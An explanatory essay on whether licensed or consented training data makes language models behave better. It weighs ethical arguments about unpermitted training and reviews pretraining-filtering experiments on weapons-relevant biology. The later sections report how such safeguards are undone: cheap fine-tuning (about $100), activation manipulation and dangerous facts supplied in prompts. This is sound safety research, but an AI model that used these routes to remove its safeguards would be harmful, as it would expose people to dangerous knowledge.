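# Responsible by origin or responsible by conduct: what training-data provenance says about a model's harmful outputs

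## Two things people mean by a responsible model

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, and few of the writers agreed to that use. When developers, journalists and regulators call a model "ethical" or "responsible", they can mean two different things. Sometimes they are referring to the origin of the training text, and mean that the developer had permission to use it, paid for it, or at least kept a record of it. At other times they are referring to the model's conduct, such as refusing to help plan a poisoning, not abusing its users and not reciting strangers' phone numbers.

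A *provenance claim* is a statement that a model is responsible because of how its developer obtained the training data. Fairly Trained certifies generative AI companies on this basis. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires every item of training data to be provided under a contract with someone entitled to grant its use, covered by a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The company must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records. None of the requirements concerns what the model produces, though VentureBeat's headline about the launch used the phrase "more ethical AI".

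A *behavioural claim* is that a model is responsible because of what it does and refuses to do in use. Google makes one in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), reporting that its testers saw "minimal policy violations" even with the external safety filters switched off. The policies prohibit content such as sexual material involving children. Some developers make both claims. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from Swiss public institutions. The developers leave websites that object to AI crawlers out of the training data, and they also publish a charter of principles for the models' behaviour.

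The two claims are easy to confuse. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several universities, says that a checklist question about safeguards against misuse does not apply to it, partly because its models are small and partly because the training text is "grounded in publicly licensed encyclopedic sources rather than web scrape". The paper also cites an outside rating of the text's safety, so its case does not rest on licensing alone. A model's size and the encyclopedic character of its sources affect what it can do in a way that the licence does not, since Wikipedia's articles on a nerve agent and on tulips carry the same licence.

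### From text to model

Work on a model starts with collecting text. Modern collections run to trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Much of the text comes from web crawls, in which software visits pages and copies them. At this point a developer can leave documents out or alter them. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders before training any models.

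*Pretraining* comes next and is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve similar predictions. After trillions of such steps, the developer has a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers can intervene here too, by changing the mixture of sources or how they score the predictions. The Apertus team leaves a random subset of tokens out of the scoring, so the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. This makes *memorisation*, the ability to reproduce training text word for word or nearly so, less likely.

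*Post-training* is the later training that shapes how a model responds to people. Developers show the model good answers, reward answers that human or machine judges prefer, or train it towards written principles. Much of what users notice as manners, including refusals, comes from this stage. But the division between stages is a convention, and PleIAs combined all its training in a single stage. It designed about a fifth of the rows in its main question-and-answer task to have a refusal, a correction or a hedge as the right response.

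A provenance claim can be true of a model's pretraining but not of its later training. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "vegan models" for *permitted-text models*, which are pretrained only on licensed, openly licensed or out-of-copyright text. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) looked at a model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. He thought the base model qualified but the chat version did not quite, because its makers had used Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, to judge its answers and supply practice conversations.

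The last step is release. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can screen inputs and outputs, and can withdraw the model. It gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further. *Tamper resistance* is how much of this further training a safeguard can withstand. Because any single measure may fail, developers increasingly combine measures from training, deployment and later monitoring, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

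### What counts as permission

People who argue about training data often treat consent, licence, public domain, opt-out and traceability as near-synonyms, which they are not.

Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use, and it can be narrow. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) treats training, the later use of the model and the spread of its output as separate points at which a rights holder may agree or decline. A novelist might let a company train on a book but refuse to have the model imitate it. It also matters who consents. Fairly Trained accepts a licence from a record label or a stock image library as consent, even if nobody asked the musician or the photographer. Its *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* acknowledges that creators disagree about whether that is enough.

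Kandpal and colleagues count a text as openly licensed if the copyright holder lets anyone access, use, modify and share it for any purpose, which rules out the common licences that forbid commercial use. They concede that someone who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind. Licence labels can also be wrong. Sometimes a person reposts a protected work under a licence they had no right to give, which the researchers call "license laundering". They dropped several well-known sources because they could not trust the labels. A licence on a whole collection also may not cover the documents inside it.

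A work in the public domain can be used without permission because its copyright has expired, the law never granted one (as with documents by US federal employees), or the owner gave it up. The US cut-off for expired copyright is currently 1 January 1931. For most of these works, the question of consent never arose, and nobody is left to ask.

An *opt-out* is a signal from an owner that their material must not be used for training. European Union law permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rights holder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means", usually with a line in robots.txt, a small file of instructions for crawlers. The absence of such a line is weak evidence that the owner agrees. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled about 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites and found that between 0.70% and 3.82%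 opted out, depending on the country. The owners of the other sites may approve, may not care, or may never have heard of the option.

The presence of the line is not very good evidence that the site's owner chose to opt out, either. Lawenda traced 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country, to defaults set by a platform or hosting company. On platforms where the opt-out was on by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. One e-commerce platform's template accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. The people who maintain a website also often do not own the work that appears on it, as *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found for collections of images and captions.

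Traceability means that somebody can follow an item back to a recorded origin. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), a paper on licensed AI copies of people's likenesses, warns against treating such a record as proof of permission. It proposes a test in which adding the record, without changing the authorisation, should not change the decision to allow a use. The same reasoning applies to text, because a developer can log the address and date of every page in a crawl without asking any author for permission. A full list of inputs also doesn't show which of them contributed to a given answer. Estimating that is called *data attribution*, which Kandpal and colleagues describe as an active area of research.

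### Choosing text by permission and choosing it by content

*Permission filtering* means selecting training documents by their legal status or their owner's consent, while *content filtering* means selecting them by what is written in them. Thomas Dixon's *The Clansman*, a 1905 novel that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan, passes a permission filter because it is out of copyright in the United States, but a content filter for racist text should reject it. Sam McBratney's *Guess How Much I Love You*, a 1994 picture book about two hares, would pass a content filter, but it is still in copyright, so a developer who filters by permission must leave it out unless they have a licence.

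The two jobs require different evidence. To establish permission, a developer needs facts from outside the text, such as dates, contracts and the owner's identity. Kandpal and colleagues found that a Creative Commons notice on a web page might cover only one picture, so they checked the thousand largest web domains in their collection by hand. To judge content, a developer examines the text itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on weapons-relevant biology by searching for documents that contained several terms from a blocklist. In one version, a trained classifier then checked some of these documents. They started with an ordinary web crawl and did not select text by permission.

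A developer can attend to both the origin of the training text and the model's conduct. After choosing text by legal status, Kandpal and colleagues ran classifiers over it to reduce "toxic or inappropriate content", so they evidently did not expect the legal selection to have removed it.

### Kinds of harmful output

Harmful output is anything a model produces that injures someone or helps one person injure another. Different kinds depend on the training text in different ways, so they should be considered separately.

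*Dangerous knowledge* consists of precise facts, found in a small share of documents, that help someone cause serious harm, such as which mutations let a virus spread through the air between mammals. *Harmful propensity* is a tendency to act badly, such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. It doesn't require rare facts, since a model that agrees to write a threatening letter needs only everyday English.

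O'Brien and colleagues made this distinction to explain results that seemed to conflict. Their own models, pretrained without the biology text, still lacked that knowledge after a good deal of adversarial retraining. Other teams had removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering may work against knowledge but not against propensities. This needs testing on more than one field of knowledge.

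The remaining kind is output that copies or exposes someone's material, such as a page of a novel or a private address. Permission matters most directly here, because a model that recites a living novelist may infringe copyright, while one that recites Dickens does not. But permission doesn't ensure privacy. The Common Pile includes openly licensed discussions among programmers and public-domain chat logs, and an open licence on a conversation does not remove a phone number from it. The kinds can overlap, as when a model answers an innocent question with a memorised racist passage.

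### Origin and conduct side by side

If good origin guaranteed good conduct, or bad origin bad conduct, two of the four cells below would be empty.

| | Reported conduct mostly good | Harmful output or knowledge on record |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted text, or objections respected** | Apertus 1.5: Xu and colleagues respect opt-outs and publish a charter for conduct | Wieszcz-XIX: mostly public-domain Polish text, antisemitic output |
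| **Permission not the basis of selection** | Gemma 4: few policy violations in Google's own tests | *Deep Ignorance* baseline: O'Brien and colleagues left the weapons-related biology in |

The Wieszcz-XIX models are the clearest case of bad conduct by models trained on permitted text. Kocur (2026) trained them from scratch on Polish print from 1800 to 1918 and warns in *Wieszcz-XIX* that they reproduce the prejudices of the period. The *Deep Ignorance* baseline, a research model not trained to refuse requests, got about half the questions right on a four-option test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Gemma 4 is in the lower row because Google does not present it as a permitted-text model, though this does not prove that any owner objected.

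Apertus fits its cell only loosely, in both training data and conduct. Respecting opt-outs is not the same as obtaining consent, so Apertus is not strictly a permitted-text model. Its conduct is also middling. On a benchmark of unsafe requests that involve images, Xu and colleagues scored its released versions as safe between 62% and 72% of the time, compared with 82% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

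Four examples can show that the source of a model's training data does not determine how the model behaves. They cannot show whether training on permitted text makes harmful outputs more or less likely, since the models also differ in size, age and post-training. They also have no bearing on a separate reason to care about provenance, the view that using a writer's work without asking is wrong however well the model behaves afterwards.

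Evidence can address three narrower questions. The first is whether the origin of a model's training text affects how much harm its output does. The second is which interventions reduce that harm, and at which stage. The third is whether talk about origin takes effort, money or scrutiny away from work on conduct, an effect known as *crowding out*.

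## The arguments for and against a link between consent and harm

Anyone who expects a model to behave better because its developer asked permission to use the training data is making a causal claim. The calculation developers run during pretraining gives a strong reason to doubt the simplest version of that claim.

### What the training calculation uses

The training software scores the model's predictions for a passage of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ. This score, called the loss, is lower when the model predicts better:

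L(θ) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The symbol θ stands for all of the model's weights. The p term is the probability that a model with those weights gave to the token that really came next, given the tokens before it, and Σₜ adds up the results over every position t. The logarithm makes a bad prediction costly. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds about 0.7 to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

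θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and η sets the step size.

This calculation uses only tokens, weights and settings such as η. It has no term for consent, a licence, a payment or the date a copyright expires. Pearl Buck's novel *The Good Earth* was published in 1931, so its United States copyright lasts until the end of 2026, and anyone can use it there from 1 January 2027. If a developer trained a model on 31 December 2026 on a collection that includes the novel, then repeated the run the next day with the same starting weights, document order and random settings, the two models would be identical apart from rounding differences in the hardware.

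A refusal can appear in the text itself. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes statements that forbid AI training, printed on the copyright pages of novels. A sizeable minority of recent books carry them. If a developer ignores such a statement and trains on the book, the model is trained to predict the statement like any other sentence and gets slightly better at writing similar ones.

Permission affects a model only through the developer's decision about which documents to include. The loss over a whole collection is a weighted sum, Σ w(d) × ℓ(d; θ), where ℓ(d; θ) is the loss on document d and w(d) is the number of times the developer uses that document. Permission filtering sets w(d) to zero for every document that lacks permission. Once the developer has fixed the weights, the documents' legal status has no further influence on the model. Permission as such therefore cannot improve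 a model's conduct, but permitted documents may differ in content from the rest, and that difference could matter a good deal.

Cohere, which sells language models, argues in *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* (2023) that safety depends on the learning method, testing and deployment as well as on the data. It cites a set of news stories in which 9% of the doctors were women, when about 40% of doctors in the United States were. Licensing those stories would not correct the imbalance. Cohere adds that models tend to amplify bias in their training data, and that reducing bias in a base model had not reliably reduced it in products built on that model. This evidence is about bias and has little bearing on dangerous knowledge.

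### How permission can still affect harm

Permitted text differs systematically from other text, so training only on it could reduce some kinds of harmful output and increase others. Copyright expires with age, so out-of-copyright books reflect the attitudes of earlier periods. Governments and scientists publish openly far more often than bloggers do. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, and Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the collection covers blogs, hobbies and sport poorly. Such a collection probably contains fewer insults than a web crawl, but it may contain more old-fashioned racism, and its many open-access biomedical papers could give it more facts that are useful for weapons.

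Permitted text is also scarcer. To train a model on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, whereas Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on less text tends to be less capable, which makes it less useful to a poisoner but more likely to give a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. Repetition also makes memorisation more likely, so a phone number that a privacy filter missed could be easier to extract.

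Openness is a more promising link between consent and harm. A developer who may legally share the training text can publish it, and outsiders can then search it for material that should not be there. Unlicensed collections are harder to share, and copyright complaints forced the removal of one, the Pile. But publication and permission don't always go together. LAION-5B is a public collection of nearly five billion captioned images that its makers gathered by crawling the web. Researchers could examine it and report images of child sexual abuse, as the philosopher Trystan Goetze notes in *AI Art is Theft* (2024). A collection of newspaper archives licensed under confidential contracts might be closed to everyone outside the company.

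When a model recites a living author's work, the harm can be the lack of permission itself. In that case, a claim about where the training data came from is directly relevant to the model's conduct, if the author agreed to reproduction as well as training.

Leaving out a particular person's work can also remove an ability. Goetze describes how users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to their requests produced better fantasy scenes. Rutkowski and other artists say demand for their commissions has since fallen. The developer disabled the feature after Rutkowski complained, but the imitation would presumably have been worse from the start if the training data had excluded his pictures. Artists who want their work excluded may struggle to achieve this. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* points out that photographers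 can block crawlers from their own websites but not from an advertisement on someone else's site that uses one of their photographs.

Permission might also correlate with good conduct without causing it. A company that is careful about contracts may also be careful about testing. Licensed models would then behave better on average, even though changing the legal status of their training text would not change their behavior. The reverse is just as easy to imagine, if spending on lawyers reduces the budget for testing.

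### Two invented collections

Whether permission filtering lowers a collection's share of harmful documents depends on which documents have permission. In a hypothetical example, a developer starts with 100,000 documents of equal length, of which 2,000 are harmful.

In collection A, the harmful documents are mostly abusive forum posts, which few people have licensed. Only 5% of them have permission, compared with 20% of the harmless documents. In collection B, the harmful documents are mostly racist books and pamphlets, many of them out of copyright. Half of the harmful documents have permission, again compared with 20% of the harmless ones.

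| Invented example | Before filtering | A after filtering | B after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents | 98,000 | 19,600 | 19,600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 19,700 | 20,600 |
| Harmful share | 2.0% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Keeping only documents that have permission multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless documents by a/b, where a is the fraction of harmful documents that have permission and b is the fraction of harmless ones that do. Filtering therefore helps only if a is smaller than b. The multiplier is 0.25 in A and 2.5 in B, so the same rule reduces the harmful share in A and increases it in B.

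Collection B also has half as many harmful documents as before, but it is now so small that a developer who still wants 100,000 documents' worth of training must go through it almost five times. The model then trains on harmful documents about 4,900 times, up from 2,000. In collection A, the figure falls to about 500.

Nobody can work out a and b from the licences, and a developer who has assessed the documents' content could remove the harmful ones. The arithmetic also covers only the training text, so experiments would have to measure how much the harmful share affects a model's output.

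### The moral objection to taking work without asking

Many people who want AI companies to ask permission before training on someone's work object to the taking itself and aren't predicting how the model will behave. Goetze compares a developer who trains on scraped art to someone who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake with it. The baker's work doesn't create a right to the grain, however good the cake is.

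Artists were already calling image generators theft, and Goetze argues that what is taken is the artists' labour. Other kinds of theft fit the complaint less well. Nobody has lost an original, and though generators sometimes reproduce a training image, they do so too rarely for that to be the main complaint. Imitating an artist's style can take work away from the artist, but not every use of a generator does this. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and so own what they make by mixing that labour with materials they were free to use. On this view, a painter who turns common techniques and ideas into a picture owns the picture, and a developer who uses it without permission has taken the painter's labour.

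However, artists learn from one another without asking, and if that isn't theft, training a model may not be either. Goetze answers that artists put their work online on the understanding that other people would look at it and learn from it. That understanding didn't cover mass copying to build image generators, so developers needed explicit consent. By going ahead without it, they treated artists merely as a means, which Immanuel Kant thought disrespectful to any person. For Goetze, the wrong lies in using something outside the setting in which its owner shared it, as when a social network invites people to share details with their friends and then uses those details to target advertising.

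This argument is easier to apply to the past than to the present. Most artists who posted pictures in 2015 had no idea that anyone would train a generator on them, but someone who posts a picture in 2026 very likely knows it could happen. If the wrong depended only on what people expected, companies could make scraping acceptable by doing it for long enough. So the argument needs a norm about what people may fairly demand, which is harder to establish than what they foresaw.

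Goetze also objects that generators are unfair. They work at a speed and scale that no human can match, so large technology companies gain while artists, many already badly paid, lose opportunities. Goetze thinks royalties would not fix this. Consent would not fix it either, because a generator trained entirely on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures could undercut illustrators just as quickly. The Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre, asks how critics would feel about a model trained only on public-domain art. If they would still object, their complaint is about something other than permission.

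*The Author Is Sovereign* (2025) takes a stricter view of consent. It argues that anyone who wants to reuse a work must negotiate directly with its creator, and that "the public good is not a license for exploitation". This requirement rules out most deals a publisher or government might make on an author's behalf.

Some critics object mainly to the lack of payment. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes unpaid training on writers' work as exploitation and treats it as a safety problem in its own right. It reports that writers in a survey of more than 2,000 members of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, unanimously opposed the use of their work without permission and compensation.

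Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025) argue in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* that creators did not give their labour as a gift, so AI companies that benefited from it should pay roughly its market value. Under this legal remedy, creators could not stop the training, so it would satisfy those who object to working for nothing but not those who object to being used without being asked. *Dream machine* (2026) similarly distinguishes creators who want to give or refuse consent from those who want companies to identify whose work shaped an output and pay where appropriate. Companies could meet the second demand without stopping training.

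Privacy complicates the link between consent and harm because it also protects people who did not write the text. An author who licenses a memoir can consent for themselves, but not for a sister whose illness it describes. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *Ethical Risk Assessment of the Data Harnessing Process of LLM*, list the use of personal information without safeguards as a wrong separate from the use of unpaid or copyrighted work.

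### Whether the wrong passes to users

Many people think it can be wrong to benefit from an injustice that someone else committed, which could apply to a school that subscribes to a chatbot even though the school scraped nothing itself. In *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Unterreiner considers people who benefit from an injustice they oppose, and suggests that their duty to give up the gains may depend on what they intended in acquiring and using them. On that view, a translator who dislikes scraping but needs a chatbot for work owes less than a company that planned its product around text it didn't pay for.

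The philosopher Karl de Fine Licht doubts that such arguments can support strict rules. *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (de Fine Licht, 2025) examines whether universities should stop students from using generative AI because of how companies make it. The article deals mainly with badly paid data workers, energy use and privacy, but de Fine Licht says that the same reasoning applies to scraping. One argument for restriction is that a university's decision affects the harm, but it hardly does, because companies build general-purpose models whatever any one university decides. Another is that taking part is wrong even if it makes no difference. De Fine Licht replies that a university that followed this principle consistently would have to give up many of its ordinary activities.

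The reply is effective against a demand for complete purity. But a university can still prefer the cleaner of two similar products, much as people buy fair-trade coffee without investigating the rest of their groceries. The reply also doesn't excuse the developer, who did the copying and could have chosen not to.

*AI, art and morality* counts the extraction of data as a moral flaw in AI-generated art, then looks for conditions under which using the technology is artistically worthwhile despite that flaw. If that is right, bad provenance is always a reason against using a model, but not necessarily a decisive one.

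### Replies in defence of unpermitted training

People who defend training without consent often compare it to reading. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) argues that anyone who can lawfully obtain information may read it, analyse it and build on it, and that this freedom should extend to AI. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with money in AI companies, but people with no such stake also support the argument. The philosopher James McIntyre wants creators to be able to restrict training, yet he writes of human and machine learning that "it's not remotely clear what the qualitative difference would amount to".

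Jonas Bozenhard, a critic who quotes McIntyre in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), thinks machine training differs from human learning. He points out that we can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* and blame a plagiarist because both can give reasons for how they used someone else's work, which a model cannot do. Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on this kind of responsibility, and that the difference could justify restricting machine training without restricting human learning.

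The weak point is that people build models, and the developer who chose the training data can give reasons for that choice, good or bad. Bozenhard anticipates this, and worries that so many people may share responsibility that there is too much of it to be useful. That is a practical difficulty, and companies regularly answer for decisions that many employees made. Bozenhard also leaves open what legal right would follow from the idea.

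McIntyre's solution relies on website owners. Just as an art gallery may forbid photography while letting visitors look at the pictures, a website may block AI crawlers while letting people read. Bozenhard objects that this gives control to the site, not the artist. Few artists can bargain with Instagram, whose owner, Meta, trains its models on public posts dating back to 2007.

Defenders also appeal to the law. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) reports that critics call training exploitation or even theft, while supporters rely on exceptions for text and data mining in the European Union and on fair use in the United States, which permits some copying without the owner's agreement. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that copyright has always had such limits and points out that search engines can lawfully crawl websites. This is a good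 answer to the claim that all unpermitted copying is unlawful, but not to Goetze's argument about what the law ought to protect. Goetze acknowledges that American courts have not accepted that labour alone creates copyright since a 1991 Supreme Court ruling.

One argument for allowing some unpermitted copying is that useful models benefit the public. A version of this argument is also meant to appeal to authors. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) warns that requiring every developer to have a licence would create an uncompetitive market that "probably does not pay authors". Large publishers hold much of the material, and companies that collected their data early would keep their advantage over newcomers. If the prediction is correct, a licence requirement would fail many of the people it was meant to protect. But the prediction is only about who would be paid, so it doesn't answer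 an author who wants to refuse permission.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan see danger in both possible outcomes under copyright law. If courts treat training as infringement, the damages could end generative AI. If courts treat it as fair use, creators earn nothing from it and have less reason to create, and developers may end up training models on other models' output, which degrades the models being trained.

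The first half of that dilemma now looks overstated. Kandpal and colleagues trained models on permitted text that performed about as well as older models with similar training budgets, so a ban on unpermitted text would make the field smaller and more expensive rather than end it. They cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a typical pretraining collection would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. The largest companies might afford that, but a university laboratory could not.

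Another argument based on cost is that consent is impracticable, because a web crawl contains the work of millions of people whom nobody could contact individually. But a developer who cannot ask for permission can still leave the work out. To excuse using it anyway, the developer has to argue that the model's public benefit justifies the taking. The disagreement is then about whether public benefit can make up for the lack of consent. A follower of Kant will generally say no, while a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, will want to weigh the benefits against the harms. Tests of a model's behaviour can inform the utilitarian's assessment but will not settle the disagreement between them.

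### Whether a licence delivers consent

If the critics are right that developers need the agreement of the people whose work they use, a model trained only on permitted text may still not meet that requirement.

Among the large sources of permitted text, openly licensed work comes closest to having its owners' consent, even if the people who chose the licences were not thinking of AI. Kandpal and colleagues point out that many of these licences grant rights "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised", which is broad enough to include training. A person who applies an open licence has decided not to be asked about later uses, whereas a person who merely posts an essay online has made no such decision. Still, somebody who wrote an encyclopedia article in 2008 was probably picturing readers and school projects, so the licence is good evidence of consent to reuse in general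 but weaker evidence of consent to training.

Many open licences also require anyone who reuses the work to credit its author. A developer can list the authors when sharing the collection, but the finished model ordinarily doesn't name the people whose writing shaped its answers. Whether this breaches the licence is a legal question, but an author who gave work away in return for credit could reasonably think it unfair.

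A company can license text that other people wrote. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, deals with platforms that license their users' posts to AI companies or train on the posts themselves. Publishers can likewise license the work of professional authors. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* reports that many creators distrust publishers' deals with AI companies, partly because they don't know where the money will go and partly because the software might replace them. As a remedy, *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new legal right that specifically covers AI training. Someone would then at least be asked about that use, but it would be the copyright holder, who may be a publisher.

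Jane Austen and other authors whose copyright has expired never consented to the use of their work as training data. Goetze treats public-domain works as common material that anyone may build on, so training on them wrongs no author. That seems correct, but it means the use is acceptable because it wrongs no author, not because the authors consented. A company that trained only on nineteenth-century novels could truthfully say that it had violated no one's copyright, but not that it had the authors' consent.

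A permission filter can also discard work that its creator would be delighted for a model to learn from, as might be the case with repair guides that a retired engineer posts without any licence. Legal status is a rough substitute for what people want, but it is attractive because a developer can check it for millions of documents and can't do the same for people's wishes.

### What "responsible" should require

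The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* asks publishers, agents and other organisations that use generative AI for both good provenance and good conduct. Signatories promise to assess the risks of each use, to seek creators' consent before training a model on their work, and to favour developers that license their training data "where viable alternatives exist". The charter says that "truly ethical" generative AI depends on ending problems such as unpermitted use, but it lets signatories use existing models in the meantime. It therefore treats provenance as part of the ideal but not as a condition of responsible use today.

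Khan and Prithula propose a risk score that covers potential for harm, ethical sourcing, transparency and respect for people's rights over their data. Listing these side by side is sensible, since a buyer may care about all of them, but adding them together would be risky. A developer could then offset a dangerous model with excellent documentation, and a buyer couldn't tell from the total.

Accepting either kind of claim on its own is even worse, because "responsible" could then describe both a model trained on licensed data that explains how to make a nerve agent and a polite, careful model trained on pirated books. A customer who read the word on a website could not tell which kind of model it described.

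A developer with only one kind of evidence can state that evidence, for instance that it has licences for all the training text, or that the model refused nearly all of a published set of dangerous requests. Both claims are useful, and outsiders can check the first against contracts and the second by testing the model. Only developers that can support both should use the word "responsible" without qualification, because most readers will assume that it covers both the training data and the model's behaviour.

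## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training consistently undo existing safeguards on models whose weights are published. This is probably because safety training hides what a model learned in pretraining without removing much of it. If so, keeping dangerous text out of pretraining should give open models a more durable safeguard. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, tests this idea on biology that could help someone build a weapon.

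### A keyword list and a classifier

The team started from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected as examples of weapons-relevant biology. They had a language model extract key terms from these, then searched every training document for the terms. The search took little compute, and about 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need any further check.

A keyword list can't distinguish a laboratory protocol from a newspaper story about an outbreak. The team therefore trained a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into categories, on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier could clear harmless documents that the list had flagged. Running it took about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train one of the main models.

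Each of those models had 6.9 billion weights. The baseline model trained on unfiltered text. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents for pretraining and 9.36% of those for annealing, a final stretch of training on more specialised text. The weak filter was the same in pretraining but used the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones went through some of the remaining text twice to reach that total.

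The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the software scores each answer separately, so a model can't compare the options.

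On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the baseline but still above the best rival safeguard. Overall, their scores on physical common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology did not appear to drop.

Those tests could miss a lot. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier has 44% precision when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The strong filter didn't even use the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

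### Comparison with safeguards added later

The experiment compared filtering mainly with circuit breaking, which a developer applies to a model that has already been trained. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. Circuit breaking trains small add-on components to leave the activations alone when the text is harmless, but to turn them at right angles to their original direction when it is harmful, so that later layers can't use them. The team also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke bad answers and then trains the model not to give them.

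Filtering and circuit breaking were about equally good before any tampering. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the software scored each answer separately.

When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. A hospital that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own paperwork might therefore remove the safeguard without meaning to. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on weapons-relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. They were less robust when the researchers manipulated their activations directly, at least on the multiple-choice questions.

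Filtering gave no protection when the dangerous facts were in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and gave each model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models could find the answer in the abstract, as the baseline could. Models with circuit breaking often couldn't. Using both safeguards gave the broadest protection, but neither safeguard held up, alone or combined, when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the abstract.

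O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. This is reassuring if the model is small and looks up one fact, but less so if it is capable enough to search the web, read fifty papers and work out how they fit together.

One attempt to improve on filtering failed. The team had Claude rewrite the weapons-relevant documents with false information, then mixed the rewritten versions into the annealing text, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. The models often scored higher on the biology questions than with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that so much text about biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

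### How much resistance is enough

A figure such as "10,000 steps" applies to one attack on one model. It depends on the text the attacker uses, the training settings, and the score at which the researchers consider the safeguard removed. It is an upper bound on the number of steps needed, because a better attack could take fewer.

The figure is also small in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate from the published running times that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing.

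That estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable collection of text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining one may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make. They also say little is understood about how the collection's quality affects the attack. So the safeguard could be strong against a person with a rented computer and no training in biology, but weak against a group that employs specialists.

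Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein-sequence models, which biologists use in research. They left a sensitive class of proteins out of the training data for models of several sizes. Filtering reduced performance on that class more in larger models and had little effect on other proteins. But training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored performance, at a cost of about $80 even for the largest model. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released *Deep Ignorance* models and dispute that the missing information explains the models' resistance to tampering.

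Both papers weaken the case for treating a filtered open model as permanently safe. They don't affect the finding that filtered models contain less dangerous knowledge at release, which is enough to stop a casual user who never trains them further.

### Filtering by commercial developers

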